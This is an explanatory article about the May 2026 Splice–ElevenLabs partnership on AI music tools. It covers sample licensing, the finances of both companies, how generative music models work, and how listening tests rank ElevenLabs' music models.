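# The Splice and ElevenLabs partnership on AI music creation tools

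## What are Splice and ElevenLabs, and how do producers use samples?

Splice is a New York company that licenses short recorded sounds to people who make music on computers. ElevenLabs is an AI company, best known for synthetic speech, that also trains models to generate music. On 19 May 2026 the two announced a partnership in which Splice would build new AI tools for musicians on ElevenLabs' music models and release them later in the year, according to Music Business Worldwide's *Splice partners with ElevenLabs to power AI music creation tools* (2026). Who gets paid under such a deal and who owns the resulting music depend largely on how producers already use recorded sounds and what a licence for those sounds covers.

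### How a producer builds a beat

Suppose a producer wants to make a hip hop beat, the instrumental that someone will later rap over. She works in a digital audio workstation, or DAW, which is software for recording, arranging and editing music. Sound On Sound's *DAW Software* lists fifteen, including Ableton Live, Logic, Pro Tools and FL Studio. She opens an empty project and sets the tempo to 90 beats per minute and the key to A minor.

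She starts with the drums. She has no drummer, so she uses samples, which are short recordings made for use in new music. One sample holds a single hit of a kick drum (producers call this a one-shot), and she places a copy wherever she wants a kick. She does the same with a snare and a hi-hat. For the harmony, she picks a guitar loop, a sample that can repeat in time with a track.

A loop has to match the track's tempo and key. At 90 beats per minute, two bars of four beats last 8 × 60/90, or about 5.3 seconds. If the guitarist played the phrase at 100 beats per minute, the file lasts only 4.8 seconds, and the DAW has to stretch it by about 11 per cent or each repeat will start half a second early. If the phrase is in C minor and the track is in A minor, the producer also has to move it down three semitones. Large changes of either kind tend to make a recording sound unnatural, so producers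 search sample libraries by key and tempo as well as by instrument.

She uses Splice's Bridge plugin to hear samples from the company's library alongside her drums before she pays for any of them. A plugin is a program that runs inside a DAW and either processes or produces sound. She then writes a bass line herself as MIDI, a format that stores notes (which pitch, when, how hard) but no audio. A virtual instrument, another kind of plugin, turns the notes into sound.

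When the beat is finished, she exports the drums, guitar and bass as separate audio files, called stems. With stems, a mixing engineer can turn the guitar down without touching the drums. Someone who has only the finished mix can use stem-separation software to estimate what each part sounded like alone.

### What a royalty-free licence permits

A recorded song usually carries two copyrights, often owned by different people. The U.S. Copyright Office's *Sampling, Interpolations, Beat Stores and More*, a guide for musicians, distinguishes the musical work (the composition and any lyrics) from the sound recording (the particular sounds fixed in a file or on a disc). A producer who samples an old record copies the recording and may also copy the composition, so she may need two licences. If she replays the melody on her own guitar, she needs permission only for the composition. US law gives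 the owner of a recording no right to stop independently made sound-alikes, however close they are.

The guide uses Lil Nas X's "Old Town Road" as an example of how this can get complicated. The producer YoungKio sampled banjo and other instruments from a Nine Inch Nails recording, made a beat from them and put it in an online store. Lil Nas X licensed the beat for $30. When the song became a hit, its use exceeded the terms of that licence, and he had to renegotiate with YoungKio. He also needed a licence from Nine Inch Nails for the sample in the beat. He secured both agreements, but the U.S. Copyright Office notes that other artists with hits built on store-bought beats have had less success renegotiating.

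Royalty-free samples exist to avoid this. "Royalty-free" means that the producer pays once for the licence and owes no share of what her song later earns. Splice tells users that they can use its samples in their own compositions and recordings without further clearance, so in effect one small payment covers both kinds of right in the sample.

Under Splice's *Terms of Use* (2014, version of 29 September 2025), producers may use a sound in new recordings if they combine it with other sounds. They may also use it in films, games, radio and similar works, where it can stand alone as a sound effect. Both uses may be commercial. The licence is perpetual, so producers keep it after they cancel their subscriptions. It is also non-exclusive, so two subscribers can build songs on the same guitar loop without infringing each other's rights. The sample creator, the person or label whose recording Splice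 licenses, does not become a co-owner of the song. Splice says producers therefore need not credit the sample creator when they register the song with ASCAP or BMI, which collect performance royalties for songwriters.

Splice bars the producer from reselling the loop by itself or in a new sample pack, even after altering it, and from using it to train an AI model. She also may not hire a singer to re-record a vocal sample. That last ban goes further than copyright law, which allows sound-alike recordings and does not protect short musical phrases. For much of its catalogue, Splice is probably relying more on the contract here than on copyright.

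Under Splice's terms, a producer owns her original contributions to a new recording, while Splice or its licensors own the sounds she downloads. If she records a bass line over a Splice guitar loop, she owns the bass line and holds a licence for the guitar. Splice overstates this in *Everything you need to finish your next release*, which tells subscribers, "You own everything you make using Splice." The difference usually doesn't matter in practice, but it does when a distributor or platform demands exclusive rights to every sound in a track, which no Splice user can give, or when automated copyright detection flags her song because somebody else released the same loop first. For such disputes Splice issues a "certified license", a PDF that shows she downloaded the sample legally, but it cannot guarantee that her track won't be flagged.

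### Splice

Steve Martocci and Matt Aimonetti, a sound engineer, started Splice in 2013, according to the company's timeline in *The future of Music Creation Is here*. Its sample service, Splice Sounds, opened in 2015. The main novelty was that producers could license a single sound, such as a snare, without buying a whole pack. The catalogue reached 2 million sounds by 2018, partly because Splice bought other music companies such as Sample Magic, and now holds more than 3 million.

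Subscribers pay in credits. Every sample costs one credit, from a single drum hit to a long loop, while MIDI patterns and presets (saved settings for a virtual instrument) cost up to three. As of October 2026, Splice charged $12.99 a month, billed yearly, for about 100 downloads a month, and $19.99 a month for about 200 plus extra instruments and plugins. That is 13 cents and 10 cents a sound, respectively, if the subscriber uses every credit. The four samples in the beat above would cost about 40 cents on the more expensive plan, compared with $30 for the beat behind "Old Town Road".

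Listening to sounds is free, and so is downloading one again. Unused credits roll over each month, and if a subscriber cancels, the credits expire 28 days after the last billing period. Splice also sells plans for a single DAW (Ableton Live, Studio One or Pro Tools). These plans have no monthly credits and instead let the subscriber license up to 100 new sounds a day inside that program. The company also runs a rent-to-own shop, where producers buy expensive plugins in instalments.

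In 2021 Splice raised $55 million at a valuation of nearly $500 million, in a round led by Goldman Sachs and the investment firm MUSIC. In spring 2025 it bought Spitfire Audio, a British company that makes virtual instruments from recordings of musicians such as the BBC Symphony Orchestra. The Financial Times reported a price of about $50 million, according to Music Business Worldwide's *Splice acquires Spitfire Audio for a reported $50m*. The newspaper's sources also said Splice had more than $100 million in annual revenue and about 600,000 paying subscribers.

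Those two numbers come from unnamed people, but together they imply around $14 a month from each subscriber, which is in the range of the plan prices. The download figures are also consistent. Splice counted nearly 350 million downloads in 2024, and Spitfire Audio's *Supercharging creativity* gives one million a day, by a community of more than 10 million producers and creators. If the subscriber count and the community figure are both right, only about 6 per cent of that community pays.

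Few newer figures are available. Mixmag's *Hip hop most downloaded genre on Splice* reports 55.5 million hip hop downloads and 40.8 million house music downloads in 2025, which shows that the service is still heavily used but not how much it earns. In May 2026 Music Business Worldwide still quoted the 2021 valuation, which predates the current wave of AI music companies and may be a poor guide to what Splice is worth now.

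Splice has moved from supplying sounds towards supplying software for working with them. It launched its own virtual instrument in 2025, building on Spitfire's LABS catalogue, and in January 2026 it bought Kits AI, which makes AI tools for producing vocals. In April it released generative tools that make new material from catalogue sounds. By November it had a DAW in beta, Splice Create, in which users can type or speak commands to find a sound or group the drum tracks, for example. Splice Create runs only on Macs so far and costs an introductory $9.99 a month, according to Synthtopia's *Splice Create Combines A Full DAW With Integrated Sound Library* (2026).

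### ElevenLabs

Mati Staniszewski and Piotr Dąbkowski founded ElevenLabs in London in 2022. Their first product turned text into speech, and the first investors valued the company at $9 million. The company later added dubbing, sound effects and conversational AI, and it released a music generator in August 2025. By March 2026, users had created nearly 14 million tracks on its music platform, ElevenMusic, according to company figures in Music Business Worldwide's *ElevenLabs adds section-by-section song editing to ElevenMusic* (2026).

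Its finances have changed so fast in a year that the date of each figure matters. The revenue column below gives annual recurring revenue, which is the current rate of subscription and contract income scaled up to twelve months, not the amount the company took in over the past year.

| Date | Valuation | Annual recurring revenue | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| End of 2025 | | $350 million | Music Business Worldwide |
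| February 2026 | $11 billion | | Music Business Worldwide |
| May 2026 | | over $500 million | Music Business Worldwide |
| September 2026 | $22 billion | $600 million | ElevenLabs (2026) for the valuation, Stanciuc (2026), in *ElevenLabs is in early talks to raise at a $33B valuation*, for the revenue |
| November 2026 | $33 billion (early talks only) | $700 million | Stanciuc |

The last row is the least certain. Its figures come from people who spoke to Bloomberg, and the revenue figure comes from only one of them. ElevenLabs declined to comment, and it doesn't plan to start the funding round until early 2027. The September valuation is firmer, but it reflects what investors would pay for employees' shares in a $300 million tender offer, which did not bring the company $300 million in new capital.

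In May ElevenLabs credited this growth to businesses that deploy voice agents (programs that hold spoken conversations with customers), not to music. In September it said that enterprise customers provided 55 per cent of its revenue and that its agents were handling more than 15 million conversations a week, on matters like refunds and insurance renewals. ElevenLabs does not disclose how many people subscribe to ElevenMusic, and the published numbers don't show whether music is a small sideline or a respectable business in its own right.

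### What each company brings

Splice pays the creators of the samples in its catalogue, and its customers are used to paying for sounds. Producers can get its samples from inside Pro Tools or Ableton Live, and they already know what the licence allows. ElevenLabs started with speech before moving into music. It added a library of AI-made sounds and loops in August 2026, but it has no relationships with sample creators and producers comparable to those Splice has built over a decade.

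ElevenLabs has large, general AI music models that can generate a whole song, including vocals, from a written description. Splice's own generative tools are narrower and make new sounds from those in its catalogue. Kakul Srivastava, Splice's chief executive, said the partnership "gives us access to powerful models". Staniszewski spoke of embedding those models in Splice's workflow to reach artists directly. Cost may also have played a part, since building a comparable model from scratch would be expensive for a company with revenue of around $100 million, but neither chief executive gave that as a reason.

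## What did the companies announce, and what has appeared since?

Srivastava and Staniszewski made their remarks in the press release of 19 May 2026. Music Business Worldwide, reporting on the release, called the models ElevenLabs supplies "foundational", meaning large and general enough for other developers to build products on. The companies promised Splice's tools "later this year", which means by 31 December 2026.

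"In this second wave of AI in music, the creator comes first," Srivastava said. She was probably contrasting Splice with a first wave of services like Suno, which generate a finished song from a written prompt. If so, Splice's partner belongs to both waves, since Interspace Music's *Splice and ElevenLabs Partner to Develop New AI-Powered Tools* describes ElevenLabs' own music generator as similar to Suno. Srivastava also said that ElevenLabs' models would "help shape what those experiences can be", which suggests that Splice may still have been working out what to build.

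Staniszewski's statement was closer to a sales pitch: "Our models deliver studio-grade audio ready for commercial use." He also spoke of embedding the models in Splice's workflow, which suggests features inside software that Splice's customers already use, such as its plugins, more than a separate website for generating songs. The verb "embed" is weak evidence for this, though.

Music Business Worldwide mistakenly attributes Srivastava's sentence about "powerful models" to Staniszewski in a pull quote. The body of the article and Interspace Music both attribute it to Srivastava, and it would make little sense coming from Staniszewski, whose company supplies the models.

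### The promise to pay artists

Both companies said they were committed to AI music tools "grounded in respect and fair compensation for artists". "Artists" could mean the sample creators in Splice's catalogue, the musicians whose recordings ElevenLabs used to train its models, or both, and a plan that pays one group well might pay the other nothing.

RightsTech's one-paragraph summary, *Splice Inks 'Responsible AI' Deal with ElevenLabs*, reports Srivastava as emphasising that any AI products from the partnership would compensate the original sample creators "with every use". That would be a substantial commitment, but it does not appear in the statements that Music Business Worldwide and Interspace Music quote. RightsTech may have drawn on a fuller report or carried over the payment scheme from the AI tools that Splice had launched a month earlier. Without a direct quotation from Srivastava,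 it is safer to treat payment for every use as unconfirmed.

On *The future of music creation, built the right way*, a page online on 2 May 2026, Splice wrote, "Every tool we ship starts with sounds made by real people," and added that those people get paid when their work powers something new. Read literally, this promise covers the ElevenLabs tools too and rules out a tool that generates a guitar part from a text prompt alone. But it is marketing copy, and Splice wrote it at least 17 days before announcing the partnership. Splice also contrasted itself with competitors on that page, writing, "Most music AI starts with a model." That contrast is a little awkward now that Splice has gone to another company for models.

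### What the announcement left out

The companies did not name a product. Interspace Music, drawing on a MusicTech report, wrote that the companies had not said exactly what the tools would be. They could be anything from a button that extends a guitar loop by four bars to a generator that writes whole backing tracks.

The published reports also don't include a price. Splice can let subscribers listen to catalogue samples for free because playing an existing file costs almost nothing. A generative model has to compute each new sound, including the ones a producer rejects. Splice would have to absorb that cost, limit the number of attempts or charge for them. Its choice would probably depend on how ElevenLabs charges Splice, and neither company has published those terms.

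It is also unclear which company pays the other. The obvious guess is that Splice pays ElevenLabs as a customer. If ElevenLabs also gets something valuable from Splice, such as data or access to its users, Splice could pay less, or ElevenLabs could pay Splice something. The coverage mentions no investment by either company in the other.

It is also unclear whether the partnership is exclusive. ElevenLabs sells music generation to the public through two products, ElevenMusic and ElevenCreative, and both use the same underlying technology, according to White (2026), in *ElevenMusic vs. music in ElevenCreative*. Splice therefore can't have exclusive use of the technology as a whole. It could still have negotiated a narrower term, such as a promise that ElevenLabs won't build similar tools for another sample library. Splice may or may not be free to use music models from ElevenLabs' rivals.

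Of the details the companies have left out, the most important to sample creators is whether ElevenLabs may train its models on Splice's catalogue. The catalogue would be useful training material because its recordings come with descriptions. For example, one acoustic guitar loop on Splice is tagged soul, R&B and hip hop, and listed in E minor at 71 beats per minute. A developer could use these paired recordings and descriptions to teach a model what each description sounds like.

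The deal does not require Splice to give ElevenLabs its catalogue. Splice could send a request to an existing ElevenLabs model and get audio back. It could also supply a single sample each time a user wants something similar, rather than giving ElevenLabs the whole library to learn from. Splice's ban on AI training doesn't rule out a transfer, because it binds the subscribers who download sounds and not Splice itself.

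### Variations, Craft and Magic Fit came first

Splice already offers three AI tools, Variations, Craft and Magic Fit, which it announced on 15 April 2026 (Find Your Sounds, press release, *Splice Extends its Creator Compensation Model with New Generative AI Tools*, 2026). The ElevenLabs deal followed 34 days later. Some blogs say that ElevenLabs' models will go inside these tools, but they seem to have misread the news. Music Business Worldwide's report on the deal mentions the tools only as an example of what Splice had been doing before.

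Some evidence also suggests that Splice developed the tools itself. Music Business Worldwide's *Splice launches AI tools that compensate sample creators* (2026) quotes Alejandro Koretzky, who leads Splice's applied AI research. Splice's *The future of music is ours for the making* lists Variations among the projects of the company's research lab, along with Play, which turns a sound into a playable instrument and looks like an early version of Craft.

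Splice could still replace the model behind Variations with one from ElevenLabs later. This would be one of the easier ways to bring the new models into a product, and users might not notice the change. Neither company has announced such a plan.

### Universal Music Group and Kits AI

The ElevenLabs deal was Splice's third notable AI agreement in about six months. In December 2025, Splice and Universal Music Group, the world's largest record company, agreed to work together on AI tools for musicians. Sound On Sound's *UMG & Splice to collaborate on AI tools* describes this as a "joint exploration" and says the companies were building a roadmap for commercial products. The companies were considering virtual instruments that use AI and a way for Universal's artists to bring their own sounds into Splice's AI software. A singer might then be able to make new parts using only her own recordings.

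Like the one in May, the announcement gave few details. MusicRadar's *Splice partners with UMG on the development of AI-powered tools* called them "scarce". The press release, which Webull reposted as *Universal Music Group and Splice to Collaborate on the Next Generation*, promises "high fidelity and precise expression of artistic intent", which could describe almost any music software. Five months later, Music Business Worldwide was still using the companies' original words to describe the collaboration.

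Nothing in the reports on the May announcement indicates that ElevenLabs' models will power the tools for Universal's artists. Universal made its own agreement with ElevenLabs in September 2026, for a separate platform where fans can remix music by participating artists.

Splice's purchase of Kits AI in January 2026 was more concrete because it brought a working product with existing users. Kits AI dates from 2021 and makes tools to generate, transform and refine vocals. A producer might record a rough vocal and hear it back in another singer's voice. The company says it was the first platform with licensed artist voice models, which imitate a particular singer with permission. Its backers included the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz and the musicians Steve Aoki and Wyclef Jean, according to We Rave You's *Splice acquires AI vocal tool Kits AI* (2026).

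Kits AI claimed more than 7 million users and 80 million minutes of processed vocals, an average of about 11 minutes per user over the company's lifetime. Probably most users tried it only once or twice and a small group used it heavily.

ElevenLabs first became prominent through voice cloning, but the purchase meant that by May Splice already owned a company that worked on singing voices. Splice might therefore want ElevenLabs' help more with generating instrumental music than with vocals, and the announcement refers to ElevenLabs' music models and not its speech technology. Those models can also sing, though, so vocal tools remain possible.

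### The Splice Create beta

Splice's largest release since the deal is Splice Create, the DAW it put out as a Mac beta in November 2026. Splice already had a feature called Create, which it dates to 2023 and which lets people layer loops in a web browser. Splice's *Smarter tools. Smoother sessions* says the older feature's "AI-discovery engine" picks sounds that work well together, so the engine finds existing samples and does not generate any. A producer can export the resulting "Stack" of loops or, as Splice's *New in Create* explains, play it in time with a DAW project through the Bridge plugin. Articles about Create from before November 2026 almost certainly mean this older feature.

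The new program is a full DAW. The producer who made the hip hop beat could build the whole beat in it, using Splice's samples and virtual instruments and other companies' plugins in the common VST format. An AI assistant called Rheo advises her on choosing sounds, production techniques and using the program. Point Mode guides her through the interface step by step. She can export the audio and continue in another DAW. Synthtopia reports that Splice plans Windows and web versions, and that the introductory price of $9.99 a month is for a plan called Create Pro. The article doesn't specify whether the plan includes credits for licensing samples.

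Several of its features use AI, but most of them don't obviously need a model like ElevenLabs', which generates musical audio. The first two columns below follow Synthtopia's description. The third is an inference from what each feature does, and it could be wrong if Splice built a feature in an unexpected way.

| Feature in Splice Create | What the producer gets | Does it need a model that generates music as audio? |
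|---|---|---|
| Typed and spoken commands, Rheo | Actions in the program, advice | No, a language model would do |
| Sound search by key, tempo and harmony | An existing sample | No |
| Audio-to-MIDI transcription | The notes of a recording, ready to edit | No |
| Generative MIDI | New drum patterns, melodies, bass lines or chords, as notes | No, a virtual instrument makes the sound |
| Stem separation | The parts of an existing recording | Probably not, specialised models can do this |
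| Sample variations | New audio made from a sample | Yes |

Sample variations are thus the feature of Splice Create most likely to use ElevenLabs' models. Splice had offered this feature since April, before it announced the partnership. Rheo may also have originated before the announcement, as Splice's research lab had earlier listed a "Creative Assistant" that gave musicians creative and technical guidance.

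### Have the promised tools appeared?

As of 5 December 2026, news coverage showed no sign of a released tool that either company had described as a product of the partnership. A small feature inside a plugin could have been missed, but a major joint launch probably would not have been.

Whether Splice Create uses ElevenLabs' models is unconfirmed. Synthtopia does not name the supplier of any model in the program, but this is only weak evidence against a connection, because short articles about new music software often omit such details. The timing would fit, since Splice promised tools in 2026 and released its most ambitious AI product in November. A DAW is also a natural place to embed a music model. But ElevenLabs is well known, so its name would help sell the program, and Splice had already publicised the partnership. If ElevenLabs' models were an important part of Splice Create, Splice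 would probably have publicised that prominently enough for a news article to mention it.

Splice's own pages from June 2026 provide little evidence about the partnership. The front page of its blog listed no posts about ElevenLabs, but it featured one on connecting Splice to Claude, Anthropic's AI model, through MCP, a standard that lets AI models use outside software and data. So Splice was willing to advertise a link with another AI company, and its AI plans were not limited to ElevenLabs. The research lab's page did not mention ElevenLabs either, but it still listed Variations as a lab project two months after the launch, so Splice was evidently not keeping it up to date. Both pages also predate Splice Create by about five months.

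ElevenLabs' guide to its music products, which White updated on 30 November, presents ElevenMusic and ElevenCreative as the company's two ways of generating music. The guide would not necessarily include a tool that Splice sells under its own name. As far as the public record shows, the promised release was still outstanding with 26 days of the year left. The companies had not missed their date, and they would already have met it if Splice Create was using the models without an announcement.

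## How do ElevenLabs' music models turn a request into audio?

ElevenLabs does not appear to have published the architecture of its music models. Its documentation describes the inputs and outputs but not the steps between them. Other developers have described their models in detail, and most current ones work in the same general way. The developer compresses recordings into much shorter sequences, trains a network to generate new sequences that fit a request, and decodes those into sound. ElevenLabs' models very likely use some version of this method.

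### Compressing the audio

A digital recording is a list of numbers that each measure the sound wave at one instant. (Audio engineers call these numbers samples, but they are different from the samples that Splice licenses.) CD-quality stereo uses 44,100 numbers a second for each of its two channels, so a three-minute track contains about 15.9 million. A model that generated them one at a time would be very slow.

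Developers therefore train an autoencoder, which consists of two neural networks. The encoder compresses a recording and the decoder rebuilds it. Training adjusts both until the rebuilt version sounds close to the original.

One well-documented example is Stable Audio 3, a family of models from Stability AI that generate instrumental music and sound effects. *Stable Audio 3* (Evans, Parker and colleagues, 2026) describes an encoder that replaces every 4,096 time steps of stereo audio with a single list of 256 numbers. A three-minute track becomes 1,938 lists (180 seconds × 44,100 steps per second / 4,096, rounded up), each covering about 93 milliseconds. Those lists contain 496,128 numbers in total, so the data shrinks only about 32-fold. The bigger gain is the shorter sequence, because the generator has to keep 1,938 positions consistent with one another instead of nearly 8 million.

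### Generating music from noise

Stable Audio 3 generates these sequences with flow matching, a standard method in which a network learns to turn random noise into data step by step. In training, the developers take a compressed recording and mix it with noise:

xₜ = (1 − t)x₀ + tε

Here x₀ is the compressed recording, ε is random noise of the same size, and t is a number between 0 and 1 that sets how much of the mixture xₜ is noise. At t = 0 the mixture is all music, and at t = 1 it is all noise. The network receives xₜ, t and a description of the recording, c. From these it has to estimate ε − x₀, the direction that leads from the music to the noise. Training reduces the squared error of that estimate:

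Loss = average of ‖v(xₜ, t, c) − (ε − x₀)‖²

The network's estimate is v, and ‖…‖² adds up the squared differences over every number in the sequence. The average covers many recordings, noise patterns and values of t.

Suppose one number in the recording is 2 and the noise in the same place is −1. At t = 0.5 the mixture is 0.5, and the correct estimate is −1 − 2 = −3. To recover the music, the computer subtracts 0.5 × (−3) from the mixture, 0.5, and gets 2.

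To generate new audio, the model starts with pure noise at t = 1 and follows its own estimates back to t = 0. One step would be enough if the estimates were perfect. But many different recordings could have produced the same noisy mixture, so an early estimate tends to be a blurry average of them, and taking small steps lets the model settle on one recording.

The basic version of Stable Audio 3 takes 50 steps. Evans and colleagues cut this to eight with further training. On an H200, a data-centre chip, the largest model then generated two minutes of music in 0.81 seconds instead of 3.9, and quality improved slightly. Generating in a single step took only 0.28 seconds, but the results were much worse. Their Fréchet Audio Distance, which measures how much generated audio differs statistically from real recordings, rose from 0.101 to 0.273. A faster model would reduce what Splice spends on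 generating loops that producers reject.

### Generating music one token at a time

Other models work more like the language models behind chatbots. StepAudio 3 Music, from the Chinese company StepFun, represents each second of audio as 50 tokens, each chosen from a fixed set of 65,536, so three minutes of music is 9,000 tokens. *StepAudio 3 Music Technical Report* (Feng, Wu and colleagues, 2026) explains that the model estimates the probability of each possible next token from the request and all the tokens before it, picks one, and moves on to the next.

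Each token carries 16 bits, so the sequence holds 800 bits per second of audio, compared with about 1.4 million for a CD. The tokens therefore leave out much of the sound, and a second network, trained with flow matching, fills in plausible detail before a decoder produces the audio. Feng and colleagues enlarged this second network from 0.9 billion to 8 billion parameters and found no consistent gain, which suggests that the tokens were limiting the quality.

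StepAudio 3 Music can also plan a piece before generating any sound, by writing a text score of its tempo, metre, key, chords and melody. In principle, a musician could correct a chord in the score before hearing the result. This would appeal to producers, who often need a specific chord progression, but Feng and colleagues leave open how closely the finished audio follows the score.

### Steering the result

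Conditioning means steering a model's output with an input such as a text prompt or a recording. In Stable Audio 3, a language model turns the prompt into lists of numbers, which feed into every layer of the music generator. The link between words and sounds comes from the training examples, and Evans and colleagues built many of the prompts in those examples from catalogue information such as tempo, genre, mood and instruments.

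"90 BPM" therefore works much like "uplifting". The model has learned what recordings with that label tend to sound like, but nothing forces the output to run at exactly 90 beats per minute. By contrast, the requested duration fixes the number of positions in the sequence, and software can trim any excess.

A recording can also guide the model. For inpainting, which regenerates one part of a recording and keeps the rest, Evans and colleagues hid some or all of each recording during training. In 10 per cent of examples they hid one to ten segments, in another 10 per cent they hid everything after a certain point, and in the remainder they hid the whole recording. The model learned to fill gaps, continue an opening and generate music from scratch.

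The largest model did better at filling a gap in a track than at continuing from an opening. The Fréchet Audio Distance of the new music, where lower is better, was 0.040 for filling one gap and 0.078 for continuing. This makes sense, since a gap has existing music on both sides, while a continuation can drift. The result is also encouraging for making loops, because the join in a loop is a gap with known audio on both sides.

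### What ElevenLabs documents

The model behind ElevenLabs' August 2025 music generator is now called Music v1. The company plans to remove it on 31 January 2027, according to its documentation page, *Eleven Music*. Music v2 followed in May 2026. In the launch post, *Introducing Music v2*, ElevenLabs promised better vocals and instruments, fast rap, genre changes within a track, and songs built section by section.

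ElevenLabs didn't add Music v2 to its API, which other companies' software uses to send it requests, until June. So when Splice announced the partnership on 19 May, v1 was the only version generally open to outside developers. Splice may have had v2 sooner, since ElevenLabs invited companies to ask its sales team for early access.

The newest version, v2.5, came out on 11 September. In *Introducing Music v2.5, our best music model yet*, Mulliner (2026) calls it "a step up in quality across genres". It has the same main features as v2.

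Developers can send v2 and v2.5 either a plain prompt or a composition plan, which ElevenLabs' *Composition plans* describes as an ordered list of sections. Each section has a name, optional lyrics, a duration in milliseconds, and up to 50 styles to include and 50 to avoid. The first section's styles set the tone for the whole track.

For the guitar in her hip hop beat, the producer's software might request one section of 5,333 milliseconds (two bars at 90 beats per minute). It could list "acoustic guitar", "fingerpicking", "90 BPM" and "A minor" as styles to include, and drums and vocals as styles to avoid. Tempo and key have no fields of their own, so ElevenLabs' examples include "120 BPM" and "C major" in the same list as "polished production".

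A plan can also include existing audio, which the developer has either generated earlier or uploaded. ElevenLabs' *Music inpainting* describes two ways to use it:

- **Keep it.** The model copies a slice of the recording into the new track unchanged and generates new music around it. A setting controls how closely each new section fits its neighbours.
- **Use it as a reference.** The model generates new audio that stays close to the musical character of a slice of up to 30 seconds. The developer can choose from four strengths.

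In ElevenLabs' own apps, the reference feature is called Audio Reference. It affects things like instrumentation, tempo and mood, and ElevenLabs says it does not copy or remix the uploaded audio. The company warns that it may not work well when the request is very different from the reference, such as when a user asks for a rap track based on a jazz recording.

Of the documented features, this one best fits a sample library, since Splice could send a single guitar loop and get back something similar. Neither company has said that Splice's tools will work this way.

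ElevenLabs also offers finetunes, which take about five to ten minutes and adapt the model to tracks the user owns. A sample creator with a recognisable style could in principle finetune the model on her own recordings.

These features are only weak evidence about the architecture. The first section influences all later ones, which fits a model that generates audio in order from start to finish. New sections can also lead smoothly into audio that comes after them, which fits a model that generates a whole stretch at once. A hybrid like StepAudio 3 Music could probably do both.

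| | What ElevenLabs documents for v2 and v2.5 |
|---|---|
| Length of a track | 3 seconds to either 5 or 10 minutes |
| Sections in a plan | Up to 30, each 3 to 120 seconds long |
| Reference audio | Up to about 30 seconds |
| Download formats | MP3 at 128 to 192 kilobits per second, and WAV |
| Stems | 2, 4 or 6, split from a finished track |

The maximum length is uncertain because ElevenLabs has published two figures. The documentation page gives five minutes, as did The Decoder's *ElevenLabs Music v2 promises opera-to-metal transitions without losing musical coherence* at launch. ElevenLabs' product guide, *Music*, and its page on composition plans both give ten. The guide also lists only MP3 as a download format, so it may be out of date in other respects. When a developer at the Japanese IT company Classmethod tried v2 through the API, the default output was MP3 at 48 kHz and 192 kilobits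 per second, a higher sampling rate than the 44.1 kHz in ElevenLabs' guides.

### Why samples are a different problem

ElevenLabs built most of these features for songs, which people listen to as they are once finished. A sample is shorter, but it has to sound good when a producer cuts it up, stretches it and plays it alongside recordings from other sources.

If a model generates a whole song at 91 beats per minute instead of 90, nobody will mind, because every instrument is at 91. But a two-bar guitar loop at 91 gets steadily ahead of drums at 90, by more than a sixteenth note after three repeats.

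A DAW can easily fix this by stretching the loop by 1 per cent if the tempo is steady. A tempo that varies within the loop is harder to correct, and a wrong chord may be impossible to fix without regenerating the part. Software around the model can help. Stability AI's plugin, described in *Sharing a new way to work with Stable Audio* and still in beta, takes the tempo from the producer's DAW project so that she doesn't have to type it. Splice could do the same, since its Bridge plugin already plays samples in time with a project.

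The end of a loop must also lead back into its beginning. ElevenLabs' recipe for developers is to generate ten seconds of guitar, keep the part from 3 to 8 seconds, and have the model write a three-second transition from that excerpt into a second copy of it. The first eight seconds of the result should repeat smoothly because the transition leads back into the opening.

But the recipe doesn't mention tempo. At 90 beats per minute, eight seconds is three bars, an awkward length for a beat built in four-bar groups. To make a four-bar loop of 10.67 seconds, the developer would have to keep 7.67 seconds of audio, starting on a beat, and add a three-second transition. Splice could automate this arithmetic, but it would also need to detect where the beats fall in the generated audio.

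Single drum hits don't fit the limits well either, because ElevenLabs' minimum is three seconds and a kick drum usually lasts well under one. A Splice tool could generate three seconds and cut out one hit, but that is a roundabout way to get a sound Splice already has plenty of.

A typical guitar loop on Splice contains only a guitar because the guitarist recorded it alone. If the producer likes the guitar in a generated song, she has to separate it from everything else to use it by itself. In a blog post also called *Eleven Music*, ElevenLabs says that its four-stem option produces vocals, drums, bass and "others", so the guitar would share a stem with any keyboards or strings. A six-stem option offers finer control and might give the guitar its own stem, but traces of one instrument often leak into another's stem. Generating the guitar alone would usually be better, and the recipe for loops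 does that.

Fidelity also matters more in a sample. An MP3 at 192 kilobits per second has about a seventh as much data as a CD recording. MP3 encoders save space by discarding detail that louder sounds would mask, and the loss can become audible when a producer boosts, slows down or re-pitches a single instrument. Encoders also add a short silence at the start of the file, which can spoil a loop. A WAV file avoids both problems, but it can't add detail that the model didn't generate.

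Finally, a producer may want the same sound again, perhaps with one note changed. A file from Splice's catalogue is identical every time she downloads it, but with a generative model she has to save the version she likes. Developers can give v1 a seed, a number that sets the starting randomness, but ElevenLabs' *Compose music*, the technical reference for v1, says that the same seed and settings do not guarantee the same result. Inpainting is a better solution because it changes part of a stored recording and leaves the rest as it was.

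ElevenLabs' models could still produce good samples. The company lists short samples and seamless loops among the uses of inpainting. But Splice would have to do a fair amount of additional work, such as tempo detection, trimming and quality checks.

### How good are the models?

The benchmarking firm Artificial Analysis runs the main independent listening test that includes ElevenLabs. Its evaluators hear two tracks generated from the same prompt, without knowing which model made which, and choose the one they prefer. They must listen to at least 10 seconds of each, according to the firm's *Music Generation Benchmarking Methodology*. The firm evens out the loudness so that louder tracks have no advantage. It then converts the votes into scores using Elo, a rating system from chess in which a higher score means more wins.

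The scores for songs with vocals come from Artificial Analysis' *AA-Music-Vocal v1.1*, as of early November 2026. Those for instrumentals come from the firm's *Instrumental Leaderboard*, a list from September that predates v2.5 and relied on votes from users of the firm's website. The two lists have different reference points, so scores can't be compared across columns.

| Model | Songs with vocals | Instrumentals |
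|---|---|---|
| Highest-ranked model | 1144 (Suno v6) | 1177 (Mureka V9) |
| Eleven Music v2.5 | 1016 | not listed |
| Eleven Music v2 | 1002 | 1050 |
| Eleven Music v1 | 999 | 1002 |

ElevenLabs ranks near the middle of both lists, with v2.5 seventh of 13 models for vocals and v2 tenth of 16 for instrumentals. On the standard Elo scale, evaluators would prefer Suno v6 to Eleven Music v2.5 about 68 per cent of the time.

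ElevenLabs' progress on songs with vocals looks small. v2.5 scored 17 points higher than v1, which corresponds to winning about 52 per cent of comparisons. Each score has a margin of error of 18 points, so there may have been no real improvement. For instrumentals, v2 beat v1 by 48 points, or about 57 per cent of comparisons, and the margins of error don't overlap. The instrumental result is better news for Splice, whose customers mostly need parts for their own tracks, not finished songs.

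The vocal test also measures some things Splice doesn't need. Each model writes its own lyrics, so a model could lose votes for bad lyrics even if the guitar sounds excellent. The tracks last about three minutes, but an evaluator can vote after 10 seconds. Artificial Analysis also converts every track to MP3, which hides any advantage of lossless audio.

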